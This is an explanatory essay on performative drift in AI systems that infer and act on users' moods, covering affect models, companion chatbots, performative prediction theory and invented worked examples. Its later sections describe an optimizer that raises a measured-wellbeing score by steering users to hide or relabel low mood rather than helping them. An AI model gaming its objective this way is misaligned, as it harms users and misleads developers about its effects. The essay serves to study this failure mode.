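# Performative drift when AI systems act on the moods they infer

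## Systems that infer a mood and act on it

Some AI systems estimate how a person feels and then act on the estimate. For example, a music service may pick a calmer song, a companion chatbot may answer more warmly, or a wellbeing app may send a breathing exercise. The estimate comes from an affect model, a program that estimates a person's mood or emotion from signals such as text, voice, face or behaviour. The model uses a mapping, which is the relation between signals and moods that it learned from labelled examples.

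When a system acts on a mood it has inferred, the action may change the mood, the way the person describes it, or the words and gestures that express it. The same signals may then come to mean something different. Computer scientists call it performative drift when a model's predictions, and the actions based on them, change the data the model later receives. Researchers in several fields have studied parts of this process, but no known study follows all of it, from the estimate to the action, the changed signal, and the misreading of that signal.

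### What an affect model takes in and puts out

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows the psychologist Klaus Scherer in distinguishing emotions, moods and attitudes. An emotion is a short, intense response to something in particular, such as anger at a remark. A mood, such as gloom or irritability, is more diffuse and lasts longer. Attitudes, such as liking or hating someone, are more stable still. For a system that acts on its estimates, emotions and moods differ mostly in timing. A flash of anger may be over before the app responds, whereas a gloomy evening leaves time for several responses.

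Affect models output either a label or a position on two scales. The labels come from a fixed list, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman's six "basic emotions" (happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise). The scales are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is, from drowsy to agitated. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for the scales, which is that two numbers can place the many feelings that fit no single label. Anger and excitement, for example, both have high arousal but differ in valence.

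These systems' inputs vary more than their outputs. Schneider and colleagues list faces and posture on camera, the pitch and pace of speech, heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, along with the words people write, how fast they type and what they browse. Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call all of these proxy data and point out that how much a proxy can reveal depends on which theory of emotion is right. On some theories a face or a heartbeat is a direct sign of an emotion, while on others it reveals little unless one also knows the social setting.

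A 2026 competition shows how developers build and check such a model. The organisers collected short texts from US service-industry workers who answered the question "How are you feeling?" and then rated their own valence (from 0 to 4) and arousal (from 0 to 2). The training set held 2,764 texts by 137 people. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first overall among 25 teams. The team showed the language model GPT-5 a batch of rated texts, from the same writer where available, and asked it to name the emotion in new texts. They then converted the emotion words into positions on the two scales, because asking for numbers directly had worked no better in their trials. On texts whose ratings the organisers had withheld, the estimates correlated with the writers' own ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal,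 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Those writers were answering a question about their feelings, which makes their moods easier to infer. Phones and watches offer much fainter evidence. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) recorded phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at a Korean university, in three yearly rounds of roughly four weeks each, and prompted them 10 to 15 times a day to report how they felt, which produced 53,139 reports. Models then classified moments as high or low on stress, valence, arousal and disturbance. The score was the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen "high" moment above a randomly chosen "low" one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the four scales, the best models scored 0.60 when they had earlier data from the same person, 0.57 for new people, and 0.54 for a new round.

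These results are weak, which matters because a system's action affects the person even when the estimate behind it is wrong. If a system wrongly infers distress and sends a message of concern, the person still receives that message.

### Labels that stand in for feelings

Checking an affect model requires a criterion, meaning a measure to compare its estimates with. No one can directly observe another person's felt state, the mood or emotion they are actually in, so developers have to use a substitute. They can ask the person, or ask onlookers what the person seems to feel.

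Datasets more often rely on outside observers than on self-ratings. Of the 25 datasets that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 13 use observers alone, six use self-ratings alone, and six use both. Developers who gather faces from the web or clips from YouTube have no alternative to observers, because they cannot ask the people in them. Observers also tend to be more consistent than people rating themselves, which is useful for comparing one person with another.

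Observers' consistent labels may not match what the person felt, though. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", and then gave the same posts to other people and to five language models from 2024. They scored agreement with the users' own labels using F1, which penalises both missed and invented emotions and runs from 0 to 1. Annotators who shared the user's age group, gender and race scored 0.32 on average, those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40. The low scores partly reflect the large number of fine-grained labels, and newer models may do better, but the gap between the users' labels and everyone else's is still wide. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports a similar gap in customer-service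 conversations, though its size varied greatly by emotion. For admiration, fear and relief, more than 70 percent of the labels came from the participant and not from the outside annotators.

Self-ratings are probably the better criterion for mood, but they have faults. Schneider and colleagues note that people understate, exaggerate and misremember. Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that some participants in the competition data had given the same valence and arousal every time. These participants may have even tempers, or they may have stopped thinking about the question, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. In the study by Li and colleagues, people marked the emotions they believed their own posts *expressed*, in some cases months after writing them. Their labels record how they read their posts, which may not match what they felt while writing.

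### Three kinds of system

An estimate that sits in a log changes nobody. The trouble begins when a product acts on it.

Mood-aware recommenders are the oldest case. An ordinary recommender works from ratings, clicks and viewing history. A mood-aware one, as Hasan and Bunescu describe it, also infers a longer-lasting state such as melancholy or relaxation from behaviour and context, and adjusts what it offers, perhaps suggesting relaxing music after a stressful day. Their survey also includes a system outside entertainment, by Santos and colleagues, that uses the same method to detect boredom or engagement in students and adapt the teaching material.

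These systems are easy to over-count, because a service can play sad songs on request without inferring anything. *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint about systems that draw inferences about people's minds, offers a test that holds the observed input fixed and changes or withholds the psychological interpretation. If the recommendation stays the same, the system was not acting on an inferred mood.

Companion chatbots form the second kind. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines one as a conversational product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship, unlike a general assistant, whose session ends once it has answered a question. *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* (Ruchica S) describes a market that includes the chatbot Replika and Indian services that offer conversation in Hindi at local prices. A companion need not contain a separate affect model with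 a visible score. The language model that writes the replies may detect a user's low mood and shift its tone in the same step, and *Mental AI* counts this as an inference too if the reply depends on the mood. Such an inference is much harder to inspect from the outside than a visible score.

The third kind of system acts without waiting for the user to start a conversation. *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a research prototype that combines data from a smartwatch, a phone and earbuds to detect changes in emotional state, then offers mental-health support suited to the person. The feedback loop between inference and action is most explicit in wellbeing apps like this, because the inferred distress is the reason for the action.

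Many people now use at least the second kind. In November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. The companion figure includes people who confide in a general assistant, and it does not show how many of the systems adapt to an inferred mood. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that young people in the United States use chatbots for homework and also when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, which are moods a system could respond to. Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

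### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a student writes to a companion chatbot late on a Tuesday that her day was fine and she is tired. From the short message, its flat tone and the late hour, the affect model estimates low valence and low arousal. Because of that estimate, the chatbot drops its usual joke, asks whether she has been feeling lonely, and suggests a ten-minute exercise. She does the exercise and goes to bed. When she writes again on Wednesday, she mentions that she has been lonely lately.

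Wednesday's message seems to confirm Tuesday's estimate. *Mental AI* opens with a similar case, in which a system infers anxiety and the person's later report moves closer to the inference, and the preprint lists several histories that would produce the same agreement. The student may have been lonely all along, or the conversation may have made her lonelier. It may instead have left her mood unchanged and given her a word for it, or she may have noticed that the word brings a warmer reply. If the developer now uses Wednesday's message to check the model, the system has helped produce the criterion it is checked against, which the preprint calls post-deployment criterion endogeneity. The message is also the affect model's next input, and the model applies the same mapping to it as before.

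Sorting out these histories requires distinguishing three things: the person's felt state, their report and their expression. The report is what they say about their mood when asked, including how they interpret it. Expression is the words, voice, face and behaviour from which the affect model infers a mood. *Mental AI* adds a fourth, the treatment a person receives from institutions, which matters most for workplace or clinical scores.

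Expression, self-report and felt state can each change without the other two. Expression changes alone when the student, tired of being asked whether she is all right, starts adding exclamation marks to her messages, though she feels no better and would tell a friend the same thing as last week. Her report changes alone if, after a few weeks of hearing the word "anxious", she begins to use it for the racing heart before an exam that she used to call excitement, though her heart races as it always did. Felt state can change alone too, since a calmer playlist may ease someone's evening a little without the person noticing, so that they type as usual and still answer "fine" when an app asks.

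A person's mood, the tone of their writing and the mood they report often change together, which is why a single score can look adequate for a long time. Affect models rely on the fact that someone who cheers up usually writes more cheerfully and reports a better mood.

### Drift with and without the model's help

Models in every field go out of date because of concept drift, which is any change over time in the process that generates a model's data. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call the drift performative when the deployed model's predictions cause it, and intrinsic when it comes from any other source. For example, the student's messages might grow longer because the exams are over, which is intrinsic drift, or because the chatbot has been rewarding long messages with sympathy, which is performative drift.

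Performative drift is easier to see in hospitals than in mood inference, because readmissions and deaths are easier to count. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives several hospital examples. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. But a model that predicts readmission may prompt staff to follow up with a patient, who then stays well, making the prediction wrong. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. Both patterns have counterparts in systems that act on inferred moods. When an app responds to signs of distress with an exercise that relieves it, its warning looks like a false alarm. A chatbot that teaches its users the word "lonely" will seem to get better at detecting loneliness as they start using the word.

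Fybish and Susnjak also distinguish two kinds of change. In the first, only the mix of cases changes. A user who has become calmer sends more calm messages, and the old mapping still classifies each of them correctly. In the second, the relation between signal and outcome changes. For example, a user who used to write "fine" when they felt fine may now write it because they would rather not be asked. The model then misreads the user even if the messages look exactly as they did before.

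Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that performative and intrinsic drift can occur at the same time, and that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish which of them triggered an alarm. The Korean phone data show that causes are hard to separate even before a system acts on anyone. Accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues tested models on a yearly round that the models had not seen, but the rounds differed in students, devices, study protocol and questionnaires, and the researchers do not attribute the fall to the passage of time. Their models did not send the students songs or messages, whereas a deployed app does, which adds its own actions to the possible causes.

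## How acting on a mood estimate changes what the signals mean

Most machine learning theory assumes that new data will come from the same source as the training data, and that using the model won't change that source. An app that cheers people up or irritates them breaks this assumption as soon as people start using it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out what follows when the assumption fails. Its examples are mostly loans, traffic and coin flips, but the mathematics applies to any model whose predictions affect what happens next.

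### A model that changes its own data

In their notation, θ (theta) stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters, meaning which signals appear, how often, and with which outcomes. The rule that links each θ to its D(θ) is called the distribution map. Developers rarely know this rule, so they can only deploy a model and look at the resulting data.

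If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, meaning the size of the model's error on an example z, then the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), for examples z from D(θ)

The parameters appear in both the error and the data in this formula. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that a model can therefore lower its risk by learning, which means fitting the current data better, or by steering, which means pushing the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict. An affect model's errors could fall because it got better at telling tired users' messages from sad users' messages, or because the app had made its users' moods more uniform.

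When data change, developers usually retrain. Perdomo and colleagues formalise this as repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the one with the smallest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), for examples z from D(θ(current))

One of their examples, a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, can be recast with invented numbers about mood. Suppose that without any app, 70 percent of people who write in a flat tone are in low mood the next day, against 30 percent of people who write in a lively tone. The app's way of treating people then pushes them a little towards its prediction, so that every 10 points a prediction is above 50 percent raises the true chance of low mood by 2 points. The first model predicts 70 percent for flat writers, which raises the true figure by 4 points to 74 percent.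 The retrained model predicts 74 percent, which leads to 74.8 percent, and further rounds settle at 75. At that point the prediction matches the outcome, and retraining changes nothing. The model is performatively stable, meaning it looks optimal on the data its own deployment produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards around a single best θ by at least some amount γ. It must also be smooth, so that a small change in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to the model. The sensitivity ε, which is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in θ, must be less than γ/β. When all three conditions hold, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ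 or less. If any one fails, retraining may never settle. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained models alternate between 1 and 0.

That case arises in practice because many systems act only when an estimate passes a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off. A small change in a prediction near the cut-off can then change a student's treatment entirely. An app that sends a breathing exercise when its distress score passes 0.5 has the same jump. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can still find stable predictions in such settings, with no smoothness condition on how people respond, if the model may choose at random between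 several predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to further loss functions. It gives the usual reason for wanting stability, which is that it ends the runaway loop in which every update produces data that call for another.

### Why a stable model can still be a poor one

A stable model outperforms other models only on data that it helped produce, and deploying a different model would have produced different data. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a second standard. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that its own deployment would produce.

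In the mood example, the two standards favor different models. The stable model predicts that 75 percent of flat writers are in low mood, and 75 percent are. The performatively optimal model predicts 83 percent, but only 77 percent turn out to be low. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction pushes people's moods further apart, which makes them easier to predict. It is nevertheless worse for the flat writers, since more of them end up in low mood. Both standards measure only predictive accuracy, unless the developer includes people's well-being in the loss.

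The gap is small here, but it can be large. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the stable model is the worst model available. Every data point equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Replacing z with εθ gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The only stable point is θ = 0, but if ε is larger than γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative and every other value of θ has a lower risk. Retraining still converges to zero as long as ε is smaller than γ/β, so when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining until nothing changes leads to the worst possible model.

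Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A stable model with little influence on people is therefore close to an optimal one. Miller and colleagues respond that L is often so large that the bound is uninformative. The theorems don't establish which case applies to mood, because that depends on how strongly people's feelings and wording respond to an app, which has to be measured.

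A stable model can also pass the standard checks and still give its users no useful information. Perdomo imagines an outcome whose probability is one percentage point above the prediction when the prediction is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it when the prediction is higher. A model that picks at random between 50 percent and a figure just above it is then almost perfectly calibrated, which means that events happen as often as it predicts. But it gives everyone practically the same forecast, and its squared error of about 0.25 is the highest that any model could have in this setting. A model that always predicted 0 or always predicted 100 percent would have an error of only 0.01, because the outcomes would follow the prediction.

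Two simplifications in the framework matter particularly for mood. First, it compares deployed models only with one another. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) observe in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the definition of performative risk has no term for the case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot express what the deployment did to people. Second, the basic distribution map does not account for past deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times, but a person who has learned to hide a bad mood from an app may go on hiding it after the developer restores last year's model. Later extensions relax this assumption.

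### Separate equations for mood, report and expression

The distribution map combines everything that deployment changes into one object. That may be enough for loan defaults, but for mood it hides whether people feel different, describe themselves differently or merely write differently. *Mental AI*, a preprint posted in July 2026, has a separate equation for each of these changes. The version below leaves out the preprint's treatment of decisions by institutions such as employers.

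| Equation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| m̂ₜ = f(xₜ, rₜ, eₜ) | The system estimates mood (m̂) from expression (x), report (r) and the person's surroundings (e). |
| aₜ = π(m̂ₜ, cₜ) | It chooses an action (a) using the estimate and the context of the decision (c). |
| mₜ₊₁ = gₘ(mₜ, aₜ, eₜ, uₜ) | The next felt state (m) depends on the last one, the action, the surroundings and outside events (u). |
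| rₜ₊₁ = gᵣ(mₜ₊₁, aₜ, eₜ, uₜ) | The next report depends on the new felt state, and also directly on the action. |
| eₜ₊₁ = gₑ(eₜ, aₜ) | The action can change the surroundings, including how others treat the person. |
| xₜ₊₁ = h(mₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁) | The next expression depends on the felt state, the report, the surroundings and outside events. |

The estimate m̂ appears only in its own equation and the equation for the action. The preprint omits it from the others because an estimate that nobody acts on or discloses cannot change what a person says. The action can affect the report either through the person's next mood, mₜ₊₁, or directly. The chatbot may have changed the student's mood before she wrote on Wednesday that she was lonely, or it may only have given her the word.

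These equations also show where criterion endogeneity comes from. The developer wants to compare the estimate with the felt state, mₜ₊₁, but has to use a criterion made from the report, the expression and the surroundings. The action, aₜ, can affect all three, so closer agreement between estimate and criterion doesn't necessarily mean better prediction.

*Mental AI* distinguishes two kinds of criterion. An external criterion, such as body temperature or loan repayment, means the same thing whether or not the person accepts the model's classification. A reflexive criterion, such as self-rated anxiety, is partly formed by the person's own interpretation. Deploying a model can change both kinds. A bank that charges a risky customer more interest may cause the default it predicted, but what counts as a default stays the same. When someone rates their own anxiety after an app has called them anxious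 for weeks, the rating is evidence about a feeling but also interprets it, and the app has influenced that interpretation. Clinicians' ratings fall between the two kinds, particularly if the clinician has seen the model's score.

Like Boeken and colleagues, the preprint defines a system's effect by comparison with an alternative policy. It requires the developer to specify that alternative, because the answer will differ depending on whether the baseline is an app that makes no inference, an app that offers several uncertain guesses, or a human adviser.

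All of this is theory, and *Mental AI* reports no new data. It describes its equations as a way of keeping track of possible causes, any of which might have no effect. It also says its central claim would fail if criteria collected independently of the system led to the same conclusions about accuracy as criteria the system could have influenced.

### A thousand users and three changes

An invented example shows how much depends on which equation is at work. Of 1,000 users, 300 are in low mood. Flat wording appears in the messages of 80 percent of the low users and 20 percent of the rest, and the affect model flags everyone whose wording is flat. It therefore flags 240 low users (80 percent of 300) and 140 others (20 percent of 700), or 380 people in all. Of those flagged, 240/380, or 63 percent, really are low. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

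P(low | flat) = P(flat | low) × P(low) / P(flat) = 0.80 × 0.30 / 0.38 = 0.63

The vertical bar means "given", so P(low | flat) is the probability that someone with flat wording is in low mood. The model relies on this probability, which depends on how common low mood is and how users in low mood write.

The app now begins to act on its flags, and three different things might happen.

In change A, the app's help works, and the number of low users falls by half, to 150. People in each mood still write as they did before. The model flags 120 low users (80 percent of 150) and 170 others (20 percent of 850), so 41 percent of the 290 flagged users are low.

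In change B, the help doesn't improve anyone's mood, and 300 users are still low. Some of them are tired of the app's attempts to help and have learned to sound cheerful, so only half of the low users still write flatly. The model flags 150 low users (50 percent of 300) and 140 others (20 percent of 700), for a total of 290 again. Of those flagged, 52 percent are low.

In change C, moods and wording stay at their starting values, and the model flags the same 380 people. The app tells them that they seem low. Of the 140 people the model flagged wrongly, half accept the label and report low mood when asked. If everyone else reports accurately, 240 + 70 = 310 of the 380 now report low mood, so agreement between flags and self-reports rises from 63 to 82 percent. The model is no more accurate than before, because still only 240 of the 380 are in low mood.

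| | Start | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in low mood | 300 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Low users flagged | 240 | 120 | 150 | 240 |
| Other users flagged | 140 | 170 | 140 | 140 |
| All users flagged | 380 | 290 | 290 | 380 |
| Flagged users who are low | 63% | 41% | 52% | 63% |
| Flagged users who report being low | 63% | 41% | 52% | 82% |
| Low users not flagged | 60 | 30 | 150 | 60 |
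| Probability that moved | none | mood, P(low) | expression given mood, P(flat \| low) | report given mood, P(reports low \| not low) |

An app that receives only messages gets identical data in A and B, with 290 flat messages and 710 others. But half of the low users have recovered in A, while none have in B, where the number of low users the app overlooks has grown from 60 to 150. An optimizer rewarded for reducing flags would receive the same reward in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence besides the messages, such as data from users for whom the app infers a mood but does nothing.

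Recalculating from the new messages does not reliably correct the estimate. A developer might apply the original shares, 63 percent low among flat writers and 10 percent among the rest, to the new messages. This gives an estimate of 25 percent low in both cases, but the true share is 15 percent in A and 30 percent in B. Another developer might assume that people in each mood still write as they used to. If p is the share of low users, then 0.80p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.29, and p is 15 percent. This is correct for A but half the true share for B, and the developer cannot tell from the messages which case applies.

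In the *Mental AI* equations, the app's action in A changes the felt state, which changes the wording. In B, it changes the surroundings, which change the expression, because flat messages now bring unwelcome attention. In C, it changes the report directly. Gower-Winter and colleagues classify drift by which probability changes. With true mood as the outcome, A and B fall into different classes even though both lower P(low | flat). C isn't drift in that sense, since neither moods nor messages have changed. It looks like drift only to a developer who has used self-reports as a stand-in for mood.

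Change B resembles the behavior studied in research on strategic classification, where people adjust their data to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction. In their simulation, loan applicants alter features such as their number of open credit lines without changing their likelihood of default. Users who disguise a bad mood do something similar, but to avoid sympathy. Users could just as well seek sympathy. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms because patients classed as high-risk get more follow-up care, and a lonely user might exaggerate sadness to get a warmer reply.

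Retraining has a different effect after each of the three changes. Suppose the developer retrains on users' self-reports, and the new model flags flat wording only if more than half of the people who write that way report low mood. After change A the figure is 41 percent, so the retrained model stops flagging flat wording and users stop getting help. If low mood then returns to its old level, the figure goes back to 63 percent and the next model starts flagging again, as with the models that alternate between 1 and 0. After change B the figure is 52 percent, so the flags continue. After change C it is 82 percent, and the model flags the same people with more confidence. In this example, only change A improves anyone's mood, and it is also the only change that doesn't lead to a stable model. The model is stable after change B, where users hide their mood from the app, and after change C, where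 the app has taught some users to call themselves low.

### Predictions that confirm or defeat themselves

A feedback loop is self-fulfilling if acting on a prediction makes the predicted thing more common, and self-defeating if it makes the thing less common. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. A video service that expects someone to like a video displays it prominently, so the person is more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers take that road and fill it.

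Whether a mood loop is self-defeating depends on what one counts. Gower-Winter and colleagues count inputs, and call a loop self-defeating if the model meets fewer examples like the one that set it off. By that definition, changes A and B are both self-defeating, because flat messages fall from 38 to 29 percent. If one counts low moods instead, only A is. In change C, the prediction is self-fulfilling only in the moods that users report. Gower-Winter and colleagues add that a prediction starts a loop whether or not it is correct, and in change C a mistaken one led 70 users to start calling themselves low.

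A prediction can also bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a prophecy operative, and reserves "transformative" for one that changes the outcome to match the prediction. A patient whose doctors withdrew treatment might have died even with it, and a user whom a chatbot makes gloomy on Monday might have been gloomy by Friday anyway. The article argues that operative prophecies matter because they also hinder learning. Because the prediction helped bring about the outcome, its success is poor evidence that the model understood the case.

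Harmful self-fulfilling predictions are hard to catch because they can score well on the usual measures of accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. This widens the difference in survival between the two groups. The model then distinguishes them at least as well as before, and someone monitoring its accuracy would conclude that it was working well.

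The AUC here is the same ranking score as in the Korean phone study, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. Introducing the model then changes treatment for only one group, so a change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. In simulations with treatments that help on average, harmful models could keep or improve their AUC without any extreme treatment effect, and the improvement sometimes exceeded 0.1.

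A wellbeing app fits one row of their analysis, in which the outcome is undesirable, the system treats the people at high risk, and nobody received the treatment before. The starting figures for the thousand users illustrate this if the model reads their messages on Monday and the developer learns everyone's true mood on Friday. Without any action, 240 of the 380 flagged users and 60 of the 620 others are low on Friday, and the AUC is 0.80. If the app's messages help half of the 240, the AUC falls to 0.67. If the app's messages instead upset people, so that 300 of the 380 are low on Friday, the AUC rises to 0.85. A developer who withdraws models when their AUC falls would remove the helpful app and keep the harmful one.

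Calibration can mislead in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and stays so after deployment, then deploying it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. In this setting, if an affect model's predictions remain exactly right after an app starts acting on them, the app's actions have not changed outcomes. This is consistent with Perdomo's proof that calibrated predictions are always possible even when they influence outcomes, because Perdomo's predictions have to match only the data that follow deployment, whereas van Amsterdam and colleagues require the same predictions to match the earlier data as well.

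Their analysis assumes that the outcome is recorded and means the same thing throughout. This is reasonable for survival, but neither is guaranteed for self-reported mood. In change C, the AUC measured against self-reports rises from 0.80 to 0.86 even though nobody feels any worse. That rise is slightly larger than the one that occurs when the app makes 60 more people miserable.

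## Why an optimizer of measured wellbeing can miss the change or profit from it

The app in the worked example has so far only predicted moods and responded to them. Developers usually also want a product to raise some number, such as the share of users who seem well, the rating after a chat, or the answer to a survey question. Performative drift can then cause two separate failures. The system may miss the drift, because the developer computes the system's error from data and criteria that the system has influenced. Or it may benefit from the drift, because its objective rewards anything that raises the number, including changes in how people write or answer.

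Independent evidence about people's moods would expose drift that a system misses. But if a system benefits from drift, its score would keep rewarding the same behavior until the developer changed the scoring.

### A check that improves while the model gets worse

Before change B, in which low users learned to sound cheerful to avoid sympathy, the model was right about 800 of the 1,000 users: the 240 low users it flagged and the 560 others it left alone. Afterwards it flags only 150 low users, so it is right about 710. Suppose the developer checks the model against self-reports, and the other 150 low users, who sound cheerful, also tap "fine" when the app asks, for the same reason. The check counts the model as right about them too, so measured accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent while true accuracy falls from 80 to 71 percent.

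According to *Mental AI*, agreement between a model and its criterion can also rise because the system has changed which cases anyone can observe. If an app annoys users in low moods until they delete it, the developer loses the people whose data would have shown that something was wrong.

Collecting more data from the remaining users may not help. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model can learn about all potential users of an app from its existing users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users change in ways that make the predictions more accurate, while the wider population changes in ways that make them less accurate. An affect model could fit its regular users better every month because they have picked up the app's vocabulary, while doing worse on everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues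 prove limits on how large this gap can get and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

### The true and the measured objective

Let w be a rule that turns a mood into a number, for example 0 if a person is in low mood and 1 if they are not. A policy, π, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In the notation of the *Mental AI* equations, the two objectives are:

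| | Objective | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| True | J(π) = average of w(mₜ) | Better moods |
| Measured | Ĵ(π) = average of w(m̂ₜ), where m̂ₜ = f(xₜ, rₜ, eₜ) | Better moods, or any change in expression, reports or surroundings that the model reads as a better mood |

The true and measured objectives average over the same users and times. They differ only in that the true one uses the felt state, m, and the measured one uses the estimate, m̂. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, an essay on devices that would shape experience by steering brain activity, gives a simple example of the consequences. A controller rewarded for lower reported distress might relieve the distress or make the person less inclined to report it.

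In the worked example, the measured objective is the share of users the model does not flag. It starts at 0.62 and rises to 0.71 under both A, where half of the low users recover, and B, where none do.

Under a further change, D, the app replies warmly and at once to lively messages but answers flat ones with a long questionnaire. Nobody's mood changes, but low users learn to avoid the questionnaire, and only 25 percent of them still write flatly. The model flags 75 low users and 140 others, so the score is 0.785.

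| | Start | Change A | Change B | Change D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: share of users not in low mood | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Measured: share of users not flagged | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.785 |
| Low users who write flatly | 80% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Low users not flagged | 60 | 30 | 150 | 225 |

An optimizer choosing by this score ranks D above real help. The reason is visible in the arithmetic that links the two objectives, with every quantity expressed as a share of all users:

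measured = true + low users the model misses − other users it flags

At the start this gives 0.70 + 0.06 − 0.14 = 0.62, and under D, 0.70 + 0.225 − 0.14 = 0.785. On average, a flagged low user who learns to hide a bad mood adds slightly more to the score than one who recovers, because one in five people who are not low still write flatly, so the model would still flag some of the recovered users.

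To beat D through help alone, the app would have to cut the number of users in low mood from 300 to fewer than 25. Even if there were none, the score would be only 0.80.

An optimizer's choice also depends on how hard each route is. From the starting point, lowering the share of users in low mood by ten points raises the score by six points, and lowering flat wording among those users by ten points raises it by three. Changing how they write therefore raises the score more for the same effort once it is more than twice as easy as changing how they feel. That ratio comes from invented figures, but wording is probably often easier to change than mood, since people can alter what they type in a second.

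Asking people how they feel does not remove the problem. If everyone reports accurately, the share of users who say they are not low starts at 0.70. An app that persuades half of the low users to call their state "just tired" raises this share to 0.85, just as it would if half of them had recovered. A score can also rise when no individual changes. If 100 of the 300 low users delete the app, the share of remaining users not flagged rises from 0.62 to 0.67.

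All of this can happen without a firm wanting the wrong outcome, though some firms may want it. Fybish and Susnjak describe "performative power", a firm's ability to steer a population through its predictions, and note that a firm with a lot of this power can steer people towards whatever is more profitable. Fekete writes that a company may prefer a product that keeps people coming back over one that leaves them satisfied and able to stop using it.

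An objective that rewards only accuracy can also favor steering, as with the 83 percent prediction in the earlier mood example. For yes-or-no outcomes, *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that minimizing performative risk may bias estimates more than ordinary training does, or push the average outcome toward an extreme.

### When selection is enough

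A developer who tries several versions of a system and keeps the best-scoring one may find something like change D by accident, even if the system cannot plan.

Suppose the developer runs an A/B test, which assigns users to two versions at random and compares the results. One version produces change A among 1,000 users, and the other produces change D among another 1,000. The scores are 0.71 and 0.785, a gap of almost four standard errors, which would hardly ever occur by chance. The developer therefore releases the higher-scoring version, the questionnaire. The randomisation worked, since the questionnaire did cause the higher score, so the mistake lies in what the score measures.

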